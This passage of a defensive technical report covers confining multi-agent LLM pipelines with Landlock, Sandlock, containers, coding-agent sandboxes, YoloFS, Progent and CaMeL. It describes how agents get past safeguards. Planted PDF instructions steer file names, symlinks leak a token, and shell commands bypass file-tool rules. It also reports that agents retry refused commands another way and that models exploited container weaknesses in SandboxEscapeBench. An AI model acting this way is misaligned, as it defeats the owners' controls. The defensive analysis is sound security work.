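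A larger gap is that `openat2` protects only the calls that use it, and the Filesystem server's check has the same weakness. If the Publisher's developer adds a spreadsheet library that opens files without `openat2`, the kernel does not apply its path limits to those files.

### Landlock: giving up access for good

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, restricts a whole process instead of one call. As Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, a program first lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading, writing or deleting files. It then grants some of those actions for particular folders and applies these rules to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses the listed actions everywhere else.

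The program doesn't need administrator rights to do this, and it can't undo the restriction later, only add more. Every process it starts afterwards inherits the restriction, so a shell command that the model runs has no more access than the program that launched it. Every set of rules that applies must allow an action, and so must the ordinary file permissions.

Suppose the program that saves reports limits itself to reading the drafts and writing to `/work/report`. If `latest.md` links to the token, the kernel follows the link, finds no rule that covers `/work/keys`, and denies access, regardless of which library made the request or who chose the name. The Writer can't get around this by swapping files at the right moment, because the kernel applies the rules as part of opening the file.

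The program that posts reports still needs the token. Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before the rules took effect, so the program can open the token, restrict itself, and then read the token through the handle it already holds. Once restricted, it can't open the token again through any path it receives. The program must keep the commands it starts from inheriting that handle, or they could read the token too.

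Landlock can also block some hard links if it restricts the process that would create them. By default, it stops that process from linking or moving a file from one folder to another. Even if a rule permits this, the file can't gain more access in its new folder than it had in the old one. A misled Writer under these rules couldn't place a hard link to the token in `/work/report`. But if the link was already there, the rule for `/work/report` would let the Publisher open it.

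Landlock doesn't control some actions. A restricted process can still look up a file's size and date and change the permissions of files its account owns. If the Writer and the Publisher share an account, a restricted Writer that can't read the token could still make it readable to other users of the machine. Separate accounts would prevent that, which is a reason to keep them even after adding Landlock.

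The program also has to list every kind of action it needs to restrict. Landlock does not restrict unlisted actions, except for linking and moving files. If a developer lists reading but forgets writing, the process can write wherever its account can. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would deny the forgotten action, but with Landlock the programmer has to supply that default.

Older kernels support fewer kinds of Landlock restriction. Salaün recommends that programs enforce whatever the kernel supports and continue, and his sample code runs unprotected if Landlock is missing. This makes sense for a photo viewer that uses Landlock to limit the damage from its own bugs, since some protection is better than none. The Publisher should refuse to start rather than run with less protection, because it holds a valuable token and reads text that outsiders may have written.

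### Sandlock: a separate policy for each stage

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source program that applies Landlock and related Linux features to the commands an agent runs. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the program. It is intended for a developer's computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute on the same machine that holds the owner's source code and login keys.

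Sandlock's threat model assumes that an attacker can influence the commands, the files they read or the code they run. It treats the Linux kernel, Sandlock's supervising process and the program that runs the agent as trusted. It excludes attacks on kernel flaws, privileged local attackers and deliberate attempts to exhaust shared kernel resources.

Sandlock combines Landlock with two forms of seccomp, a Linux feature that controls which requests a process can make to the kernel. One form is a fixed filter that blocks dangerous requests. The other pauses a request and passes it to the supervisor, which can allow it, refuse it or carry it out itself. Sandlock has the kernel enforce any rule a developer can state in advance, such as which folders a command may read. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the command does as it runs, such as which internet host it contacts.

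Salaün warns that enforcing limits on kernel resources from an ordinary process can create races. Suppose a supervisor reads a file path from a paused program's memory, approves it and lets the request continue. The kernel then reads the path again, and another thread may have changed it since the check, which is the same problem the Publisher's original tool had. Sandlock therefore leaves file paths to Landlock and doesn't pass them to its runtime rules. For network connections, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to connect. When it has to inspect a new program's arguments, it first freezes every process that could alter them, and it refuses the request if it can't.

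A developer can use those arguments to decide when to tighten the rules, for example by cutting off the network after an installation finishes. Wang and Zheng warn that matching program names can't be relied on to stop hostile code, which can rename or rewrite a tool. Yet an example in Sandlock's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2026), blocks download tools by matching the name `curl`. Anyone who copies that example should rely on the network rules for protection and treat the name check as a convenience.

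The pipeline is the feature most relevant to agents that hand work to one another. A developer can split a task into stages, each with its own limits, and connect them with pipes that carry one stage's output to the next. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage can read a private data file, and the second converts the text to capital letters but can't open the file. The company could similarly let one stage open incoming PDFs without network access and another post reports without access to the PDFs.

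A hosted model complicates this, because the Reader has to send each document's text to the company that runs the model. Sandlock's threat model allows for this by trusting the agent's own program and confining the commands it starts. The Reader could keep its connection to the model while a PDF converter it runs has no network access. If a confined command needs the network, Sandlock can restrict it to particular hosts and web addresses. For encrypted traffic, Sandlock can check the full address only if the command trusts a certificate that the developer installs.

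Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock controls which files and connections a stage can use, but not the text that passes through the pipe, so a misled Writer can still send the Publisher a false report or a bad file name. They also say that the developer has to divide the task sensibly, since Sandlock enforces whatever division it receives. Many build tools need a folder for temporary files, and if the company carelessly gives two stages write access to the same `/tmp`, that shared folder reconnects them.

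Sandlock can also hold back changes to files by redirecting a command's writes to a separate layer. The developer can then list the changes before applying or discarding them. Folder limits don't stop a misled Publisher from overwriting last month's report, but the list shows that an existing file has changed, and a person or script can reject the change. Sandlock doesn't hold back network traffic in this way, so it can't take back a report that the Publisher has already posted.

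Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on a six-core workstation. The first row of the table comes from the README and the others from their paper. Redis is a database that handles many small requests.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a trivial command | 2 ms | 7 ms | 307 ms |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 57,000 |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | roughly 1.5 ms |
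| Network round trip when the supervisor handles each message | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

For an agent that runs 60 commands a minute, Sandlock would add 0.3 seconds a minute and Docker about 18. That comparison assumes a new Docker container for every command, and a developer who keeps one container running would incur most of the start-up delay only once. In the README's Redis figures, Sandlock is about 3% slower than no sandbox, while the paper finds no measurable difference. Either overhead is small compared with the time a model takes to answer. The delay on each network message is proportionally larger but hardly matters for calls to a model that take 100 milliseconds or more.

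The evidence on security is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten tests, such as reading a forbidden file, contacting a forbidden host and reading another stage's data, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them. The developers chose these tests, which confirm that the rules work as documented but not that Sandlock can withstand someone trying to escape. More broadly, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems and permission systems with one another on a shared benchmark.

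Sandlock does not run on Linux kernels older than 6.12. Its limits on memory and processor use are weaker than a container's because it enforces them by watching requests to the kernel. Wang and Zheng checked only a handful of common tools for compatibility. They recommend a small virtual machine, or microVM, when customers who may attack one another share a computer.

### What containers and virtual machines share with the host

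A container gives a program its own view of the file system but shares the host computer's kernel. A microVM runs its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Willison (2026), in *6th January 2026*, also lists gVisor as a separate kind of sandbox. gVisor puts a kernel running as an ordinary program between the confined software and the host's kernel.

| System | Kernel | Files the agent can reach |
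| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlock | The host's | Host folders that the rules allow |
| Container | The host's | Its own image, plus any mounted folders |
| gVisor | A separate one, run as a program on the host | Its own image, plus any mounted folders |
| MicroVM | Its own | Its own virtual disk, plus any shared folders |

A separate kernel helps contain code that tries to break out. Rashidi describes a flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. Runc accidentally left open a file handle to a host folder, and a specially prepared container could use it to reach the host's files. The Publisher must close inherited handles of this kind before it starts a command. A microVM has its own kernel and doesn't pass the host's file handles to the programs inside it, so such a leak wouldn't reach them.

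A separate kernel doesn't protect a folder that the company shares with the agent. Suppose the company runs the Publisher in a microVM and shares `/work` so that the Publisher can save its reports. A misled Publisher can then read the token at `/work/keys/token` without escaping the microVM. If the company shares only `/work/report`, the same read fails even in an ordinary container.

Linux Kernel Journey's *Why Traditional AI Agent Sandboxes Fail* argues that heavy isolation solves the wrong problem, because it was designed for hostile code and an agent isn't hostile. This is right about shared folders, but agents deserve less trust than that. Rashidi cites SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses deliberately placed in containers. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions could attempt the same. The company therefore needs both isolation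 suited to the code it runs and a short list of mounts, since strengthening one doesn't make up for a weakness in the other.

Shared folders also bring back the problem of symbolic links, because the same link can lead to different files inside and outside a container. Suppose the Writer's container has only `/work/report`, and the Writer creates a link there to `/work/keys/token`. The link leads nowhere inside the container. But the company's script runs directly on the host, so if it opens the link during a hand-off, it reads the real token and passes it on, even though the container confined the Writer as intended.

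The script can prevent this by opening files in the shared folder through `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. It can then copy the contents into a folder that the Writer can't reach and give the Publisher only that copy. The Writer can't replace or edit the copy, so any check the script makes on it is still valid when the Publisher opens it.

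## Sandboxes and approval prompts in coding agents

The company could write its own Landlock rules for the pipeline, but coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code come with built-in file rules, sandboxes and prompts that ask a person to approve an action. These agents write and run programs on the user's computer with the user's permissions. Suppose the company runs its Writer on one of these products and starts the session in `/work/drafts`, with the token still in `/work/keys/token`.

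### Guardrails in six products

A coding agent's harness is the program that carries out the model's tool calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the harnesses of six coding agents. Each has built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, and a shell tool that runs any command the model writes.

The harness can check a path against rules before a file tool uses it, compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns, or run the command in a sandbox. A matching rule or pattern can make the harness allow the action, refuse it or prompt the user for approval.

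| Product | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Default patterns for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional (Bubblewrap) |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | 120 | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Optional (Docker) |
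| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Optional (Bubblewrap) |

"With fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. Bubblewrap is a Linux program that gives a command its own restricted view of the file system.

Zhong and colleagues tested Codex version 0.101.0. Codex has since moved its Linux sandbox to Bubblewrap, in version 0.115, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

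### Why a rule on the file tool does not bind a shell command

Suppose the company forbids the Writer's file tool to read `/work/keys/token`. When the model calls that tool, the harness checks the path in the call against the rule before opening anything. But if the model uses the shell tool to run `cat /work/keys/token`, the harness starts a separate program, `cat`, which opens the file through the kernel without going through that check. The kernel checks only the user's permissions, which allow `cat` to read the token.

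Searching a command's text for the token's path works for `cat`, but a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show which files the script will open. Blocking the usual command for deleting files also leaves many other ways to delete them. Allowing a program by name is a mistake too when its arguments can make it do something else, as Git's options did in the MCP Git server.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 77 of them, a shell command got past a rule on the file tools, and in 52 a filter misclassified what a command would do. Prompt injection contributed to only 21, while the model chose a wrong action in 130. An agent can get around a file rule even without an attacker, because it may respond to a refusal by trying another command to finish its task.

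These counts don't measure how often failures occur, because people publish the cases that upset or interest them. The counts also overlap, since one report can have several causes. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

In 207 of the reports, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. The harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of these, and where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

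A process sandbox closes this gap because the operating system applies the limit to the command and every process it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits.

### How Codex and Claude Code confine commands

The table shows the defaults in mid-2026, according to OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Bash is the shell that Claude Code uses to run commands.

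| | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | On in the default mode | Off until the user enables it |
| Folders that commands can write to | The workspace and temporary folders such as `/tmp` | The working directory |
| Files that commands can read | Almost all of the user's files | Almost all of the user's files |
| Network | Off | Asks about each new domain |
| Protected from writing | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` in the workspace | Claude Code's settings files |
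| If a command needs more access | Asks for approval | May ask to run the command outside the sandbox |

Under either set of defaults, a command from the Writer can read the token but can't change it. Anthropic warns that its default leaves login keys and cloud credentials readable. Blocking the network makes this less dangerous for a single agent. But in the pipeline, the Writer can copy the token into its draft, which the Publisher will post, so the token can leak even if the Writer has no network access.

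The company should therefore block reading as well. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that can deny access to particular files and folders. One sample profile denies access to the whole disk, then allows the workspace and the system files that common programs need.

Claude Code has a similar setting for its sandbox, called `denyRead`, but the sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools run inside Claude Code's own process, where permission rules govern them. If a company set only `denyRead`, it could block `cat`, but the file tool could still open the token. A `Read` deny rule is safer because Claude Code applies it to the file tool and adds it to the sandbox's configuration.

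Codex's permission profiles do not govern MCP servers, so if the company connected the Filesystem server to the Writer, that server would follow its own list of folders instead of the profile.

Shared settings and folders can also undo the separation between agents. Claude Code's subagents, which a session starts to handle parts of a task, use the same sandbox configuration as the main session. If the company built the Reader, Writer and Publisher as subagents of one session, their commands would all have the same access. Separate sessions avoid this, but two Codex sessions on one computer can both write to `/tmp` by default. The company should therefore deny `/tmp` in each profile.

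Once a user turns on the network in Codex, commands can reach any address unless the user also sets domain rules. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested domain. The built-in proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let an agent send data out.

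When a Codex command needs more access, the request normally goes to the user. The user can instead send eligible requests to a reviewer agent, which looks for signs of data theft, credential searches and destructive actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. The reviewer receives only requests that already need approval, so under the default settings it would not examine the Writer reading the token.

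When the sandbox causes a command to fail in Claude Code, the model may try to run the same command without the sandbox, which requires the user's approval. An unattended pipeline has no user to approve this, so the company should set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which removes the option.

It should also set `failIfUnavailable` to true, because by default Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Codex's permission profiles are stricter, and Codex won't run a command under a policy it can't enforce. For unattended runs, Codex has a `never` approval policy, under which it works inside the sandbox without asking for more access.

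### A working directory that set the boundary

Even a strong sandbox fails if the harness gives it the wrong folder. That happened in Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*.

When a model runs a command, it can choose the working directory, the folder in which the command starts, because a test may need to start in a particular subfolder. But Codex could also use the chosen folder as the one where the sandbox allowed writing, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session.

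For a Writer session that began in `/work/drafts`, the fault and the repair work as follows, leaving temporary folders aside.

| Working directory from the model | Writable folder with the fault | Writable folder after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/work/drafts` | `/work/drafts` | `/work/drafts` |
| `/work/drafts/october` | `/work/drafts/october` | `/work/drafts` |
| `/work/keys` | `/work/keys` | `/work/drafts` |

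In the last row, the operating system would enforce the boundary it was given, and a command could overwrite the token. Landlock and Bubblewrap could not correct this because they have no way to determine which folder the user meant. The fault allowed file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission, but it did not enable network access.

Version 0.39.0 of the Codex command-line package fixes the fault, as does version 0.4.12 of the extension for code editors. Codex now sets the boundary based on where the user started the session and resolves it to its canonical path. CIRCL (2025) gives the same affected range for the command-line package. GitHub rated the severity at 8.6 under CVSS 4.0, and NVD published the record on 22 September 2025.

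A sandbox's boundary must therefore come from the user's session and never from model output. The model may choose where to work inside the boundary, but if it names a folder outside, the harness should refuse or ask the user.

Model output can also affect the sandbox's limits through a file. If the Writer could edit the settings that define its sandbox, it could give itself more access the next time it started, so both products protect their settings from sandboxed commands.

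In the pipeline, the company's script starts each session in place of a user, so the script should specify each agent's folder. An orchestrator that is itself a model might write "let the Writer work in `/work/keys`". Because that request is also model output, the script should check the folder against a fixed list before it starts the session.

### What a person sees before approving

Sandboxes still leave some decisions to people, who tire of making them. An older edition of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation lists approval fatigue as a reason to have a sandbox, because someone who repeatedly clicks "approve" pays less attention to each request. Zhong and colleagues found 80 reports in which users had approved actions automatically, and 31 in which the prompt gave users too little information to judge the action.

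Approval prompts are hard to use partly because they usually show a command, while the user needs to know which files it will change. In one set of tests, Codex wrapped simple edits in longer scripts, and its longest command was 330 characters. The option to stop asking for approval was also hard to use, because the suggested rule was either broad enough to allow any similar edit or too narrow to ever apply again.

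In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, reported that an approval prompt for a file edit may name a symbolic link instead of the file it resolves to. Wiz recommends that the harness resolve the path first and show the real target, with a clear warning if it is outside the workspace. The harness should write only after the user consents. An "undo" button doesn't replace consent, because another program may use the changed file before the user undoes the edit.

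After the user approves a write, the harness must write to the same file it displayed. An attacker has more time to swap the file between check and use, because a person may take a minute to answer the prompt. Keeping the resolved file open while the prompt is on screen would prevent the approval from applying to a different file.

Wiz and Anthropic disagreed about who is responsible. Anthropic first replied that the case "falls outside our current threat model". Users must confirm that they trust a folder before starting Claude Code there, and here they also approve the edit. On this view, the user is responsible for both decisions. Wiz answers that a user who sees the wrong file name lacks the accurate information needed for meaningful consent.

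On 7 July 2026, Anthropic also told Wiz that a symbolic link warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report, as part of security work Anthropic had begun on its own. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files. But Wiz lists Claude Code version 2.1.42, which is later than 2.1.32. If Wiz tested that version, the warning should already have been there. Wiz does not explain the discrepancy.

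Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. The harness can easily resolve a link, while the user would have to leave the prompt and inspect the folder to find the same information. Anthropic's warning is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the user should be solely responsible.

Anthropic's position makes more sense for a folder that one person controls. In the pipeline, somebody at the company may trust `/work/drafts` in the morning, and the Writer may create a link there in the afternoon. Whoever trusted the folder could not have approved a link that did not exist yet.

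Wiz writes that most of the six makers it contacted treated the matter as a vulnerability and fixed it, but it lists only three that did so: Amazon, Cursor and Google. When Wiz published, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix.

### Files that other programs later run

Even when prompts are accurate and the sandbox boundary is correct, the files an agent is allowed to write can still pose a risk. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report for the security company Pillar that programs outside the sandbox may later run files written inside the workspace. Git's settings were an earlier case of this.

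A configuration file should be treated as code if any program outside the sandbox will run it or take commands from it. By default, the agent should not be able to write to such a file, even if it has general permission to edit the workspace, and a person should explicitly approve each change.

OpenAI gives much the same warning about Codex. It advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks, shell startup files and shared folders as sensitive, because other tools or users may run them outside the original sandbox. OpenAI's warning is useful evidence because it describes a limit of the company's own product, whereas Pillar sells software that monitors such files and has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

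Codex applies the rule to a few folders by name. In its default mode, it keeps everything under `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only, and if `.git` is a file that points to another folder, Codex protects that folder too. When several working copies use the same repository, Claude Code gives sandboxed commands access to the shared `.git` folder but still blocks changes to its hooks and configuration. Other programs' configuration files have different names, so users have to add protection for those themselves.

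The company can avoid most of this for the Writer, which only needs to produce reports. Its script can copy only the expected Markdown file out of `/work/drafts`. Any settings file the Writer creates then stays in a folder where no outside program looks for settings. The company must also keep its code editor from opening that folder, since an editor may read project settings automatically.

A coding agent is harder to restrict because changing build scripts is often part of its job. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent where possible. If the agent changes a build script, the build should also run in the sandbox, and a person should read the change before running the script outside it. They also recommend recording each file's provenance, meaning whether the user, the repository or the agent created it. Without that record, the reviewer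 can't easily tell an old build script from one the agent recently wrote.

### YoloFS: holding changes back until someone has seen them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between an agent's commands and the real files. The name refers to "YOLO mode", a common term for letting an agent act without asking for approval. YoloFS lets commands run first and postpones most of the user's decisions until the commands' effects are visible.

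When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and directs the changes to the copy. It keeps a table that maps paths to copies, so the agent sees the new version while the original remains unchanged. At the end, the user sees every file the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted and can commit or discard the changes, which the agent cannot do. An editor running outside YoloFS would keep reading the original files, so a new settings file could not affect it before the user commits.

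After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed. If a formatting command deletes the documentation, for example, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can still examine them.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS controls access to paths before a command opens them. A rule can allow access, deny it, make a path read-only, or ask the user before every access or only before writes. A rule on a folder covers everything below it unless a more specific rule applies. Rules apply to both `cat` and a Python script because YoloFS checks the file access, not the command's text. If the user doesn't answer a prompt in time, YoloFS denies access. Only the user can change these rules, and can tighten or loosen them as the task proceeds, whereas a running process can only tighten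 its Landlock rules.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code and compared this setup with four coding agents running without YoloFS. In 11 tasks, an ordinary-looking command had a harmful side effect, such as deleting source files. Another 112 tasks each required one routine file operation, sometimes outside the project or through a symbolic link.

| Agent | Outcome of the 11 harmful commands | Routine tasks completed | Prompts per routine task |
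| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid 8, left 3 for the user to review | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Failed to prevent 10, asked about 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked about all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Failed to prevent 10, asked about 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Failed to prevent 9, did not run 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

The first row shows the clearest benefit. Once Claude Code saw a list of changed files, it could recognise most of the damage without extra instructions to look for it. In the three cases it accepted, the changes seemed to fit the task. For example, one setup script replaced the project's configuration with default values. An attacker would presumably aim for such changes, so a person still has to review what the agent accepts.

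Codex's sandbox at first blocked every harmful command, so Codex did better than a count of prevented harms would suggest. Codex then asked to run each one outside the sandbox, in a prompt that did not reveal the command's hidden effects. On routine tasks, it prompted as often as YoloFS but used 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.1 for YoloFS, because it often had to run a command twice.

The tests may not reflect everyday use. The 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to notice. In the routine tasks, an automatic driver answered every prompt with "allow", so the figures measure how often an agent interrupts its user, not whether the user would refuse a harmful request. The agents also had instructions to use shell commands, so the results provide little evidence about the built-in file tools.

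Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Read and write times for a large file under YoloFS were within about 2% of those on Ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a longer test, an agent's typical work on the Linux kernel took 3.5 seconds longer with YoloFS, which needed that time to commit over 100,000 files. No user could review that many changes one by one. Most would presumably be build output, so a practical review would have to list first the few changes outside the project and any changes to files that other programs run.

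## Giving each agent its own permissions: Progent, CaMeL and mandatory access control

A sandbox applies the same limit to a path whoever proposed it. If the Publisher may write to `/work/report`, it may write there whether the filename came from the company's script or a supplier's PDF. Three research designs use more information than the path. Progent compares each tool call with what the current task needs, CaMeL records where each value came from, and SEAgent tracks information as it moves between agents and tools.

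Suppose the company wants to publish its October report, and a supplier's PDF contains an instruction to save the report under a particular name. The name might be `../keys/token`, which is the path to the Publisher's token, or `september.md`, which is last month's report. Limiting the Publisher to one folder stops it from writing to `../keys/token` but still lets it overwrite `september.md`.

### Progent: rules on each tool call

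Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a program between an agent and its tools that compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. As an illustration, a rule for the Publisher might look like this in Progent's notation:

```
allow save_report when { path match "^/work/report/[a-z0-9-]+\.md$" }
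```

The pattern accepts `/work/report/` followed by a name of lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, then `.md`. The signs `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the path. Without them, the pattern could also match part of a longer path.

When the Publisher's model calls `save_report`, Progent checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool, then the rules that allow them. If no rule matches, it blocks the call, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The path `/work/report/../keys/token` doesn't fit the pattern, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task. The model can then try another name. A developer can instead configure Progent to stop the agent or ask the user.

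The path `/work/report/september.md` does fit the pattern, so the Publisher would overwrite last month's report. The company can prevent this by writing a rule for the task instead of the role. Before any agent opens a PDF, the company knows that this month's file is `october.md`, so the rule can require exactly that path.

Progent checks only the text of the argument, so it would allow the link `latest.md`. The file tool therefore still needs a limit that the operating system enforces.

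### Who writes and changes the rules

A general assistant receives too many kinds of request for anyone to write rules for each by hand, so Progent has a language model write them, using only the user's request and the list of tools. This is safe only if the request is trustworthy. In the pipeline, the model must therefore write the Publisher's rules from the company's own request and not from the Writer's message, which may repeat a sentence from the PDF.

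Some tasks need more access as they proceed. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the agent learns only from the email that it has to post a message on Slack. After each tool call, a model therefore decides whether the rules may need to change, without seeing the tool's result, which could contain planted text. If it decides that they may need to change, it reads the result and proposes new rules.

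An SMT solver, a program that settles certain logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they wouldn't, Progent applies them at once. Otherwise, the change needs approval, either from a person or from an automatic setting. An attacker who misleads the model can't add `/work/keys/token` to the permitted paths without a person's approval unless the company has set Progent to approve every expansion automatically.

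However, an attacker may benefit from a narrower rule. Suppose the current rule allows any plain name in `/work/report`, and the attacker writes in the PDF that the report must be called `september.md`. If the model restricts the rule to that name, Progent applies the change without approval because the new rule is narrower. The Publisher can then save its report only by overwriting September's. Progent's guarantee covers how far an agent's permissions can grow, but not which permitted calls the agent makes.

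Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while their tools return text containing planted instructions. They used GPT-4o both to run the agents and to write the rules. The table shows how often attacks succeeded under different arrangements for changing the rules.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
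| No defence | 39.9% |
| A model writes the rules once and never changes them | 2.5% |
| A model updates the rules, and Progent approves every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. The last row assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who would, for example, never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to read.

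On Agent Security Bench, which has ten scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little change in completed tasks. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the model had judged an attack tool relevant to the task because its name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Rules that people wrote with knowledge of the trusted tools brought the rate down to 0%. This supports the objection that a model can write the wrong rules, but the objection matters less when people can write most of the rules themselves. The company's staff can do so because its three agents have fixed roles. Progent lets them set permanent rules that take priority, so no rule from a model can allow a call that these forbid.

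Models newer than GPT-4o resist more of these attacks on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether defences stay useful in realistic tasks, describes its own attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. Shi, He and colleagues also tried text that told the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools, and the success rate rose only marginally.

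The Progent paper does not report how much time or how many tokens the system adds. Its design requires one model call to write the rules and, if rule updates are on, at least one more after each tool call.

They also tested a multi-agent system in AutoGen with one coordinator and six specialists. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. But the researchers applied one policy to the whole team, and Progent's rules specify tools and arguments, not which agent makes the call. If the pipeline's agents shared a file-reading tool under such a policy, a rule that let the Publisher read its token would let the Reader read it too. Progent can also apply a separate policy to each agent, which suits the pipeline better, but the researchers did not test this.

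### CaMeL: a label that stays with the file name

CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, can refuse any file name that came from an untrusted document, so it does not need to recognise which names are bad. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The other model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted documents. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planner's program and calls the tools.

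For the October report, a simplified plan might be:

```
notes = read_document("supplier.pdf")
name  = extract(notes, "the file name for the report")
draft = extract(notes, "a summary of the main points")
save_report(name, draft)
```

The planner writes this before any model reads the PDF, so a sentence in the PDF can't add a step or call another tool. It can only affect the values of `notes`, `name` and `draft`.

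The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. When a program makes a new value from an old one, the new value inherits the old one's sources.

| Step | What the interpreter holds | Source label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the document | The PDF's text in `notes` | `supplier.pdf` |
| Extract the name | `september.md` in `name` | `supplier.pdf` and the extracting model |
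| Prepare to save | A request to write to `september.md` | The path still has the label from `name` |

Before the interpreter calls `save_report`, it runs a policy, a Python function that receives the arguments with their labels. The company's policy could allow the call only if the path came from the user. The interpreter would then block both `september.md` and `../keys/token`. If the company's request contained the name `october.md`, the interpreter would save the draft. The draft contains text from the PDF, but this policy checks only the path.

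The labels exist inside one interpreter, so if the Writer and the Publisher each run their own copy of CaMeL, the Publisher's planner may treat the Writer's message as a trusted request from a user. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack on three agents worked this way. The company could avoid this by running the whole pipeline under a single plan. Otherwise, its script has to pass the labels along with each message and keep labelled text away from the next planner.

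If the Writer saves the proposed name in a text file, the file holds only the text of the name, without its label. The script has to store the label separately, under an identifier for the file, and restore it when the Publisher reads the file.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. Another 22 failed under both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it because the plan did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger planner might fix. Both systems blocked 17 more tasks for violating a security policy, although every request came from a legitimate user. Because the experiment included no attacks and no unprotected agent for comparison, the runs don't measure how many attacks CaMeL prevents or how many of the failures it causes. The researchers also compared only outcomes, not time or token use.

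CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to a requirement such as "every draft the Writer starts must end up published or deleted". CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before the interpreter runs it. It translates the plan into a finite set of states, and a model checker explores every possible route through those states to look for a violation. If it finds one, the planner receives the route that led to it and can repair the plan.

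CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues examined. The other six depend on facts known only while the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those policies. In a test with seven unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails in practice.

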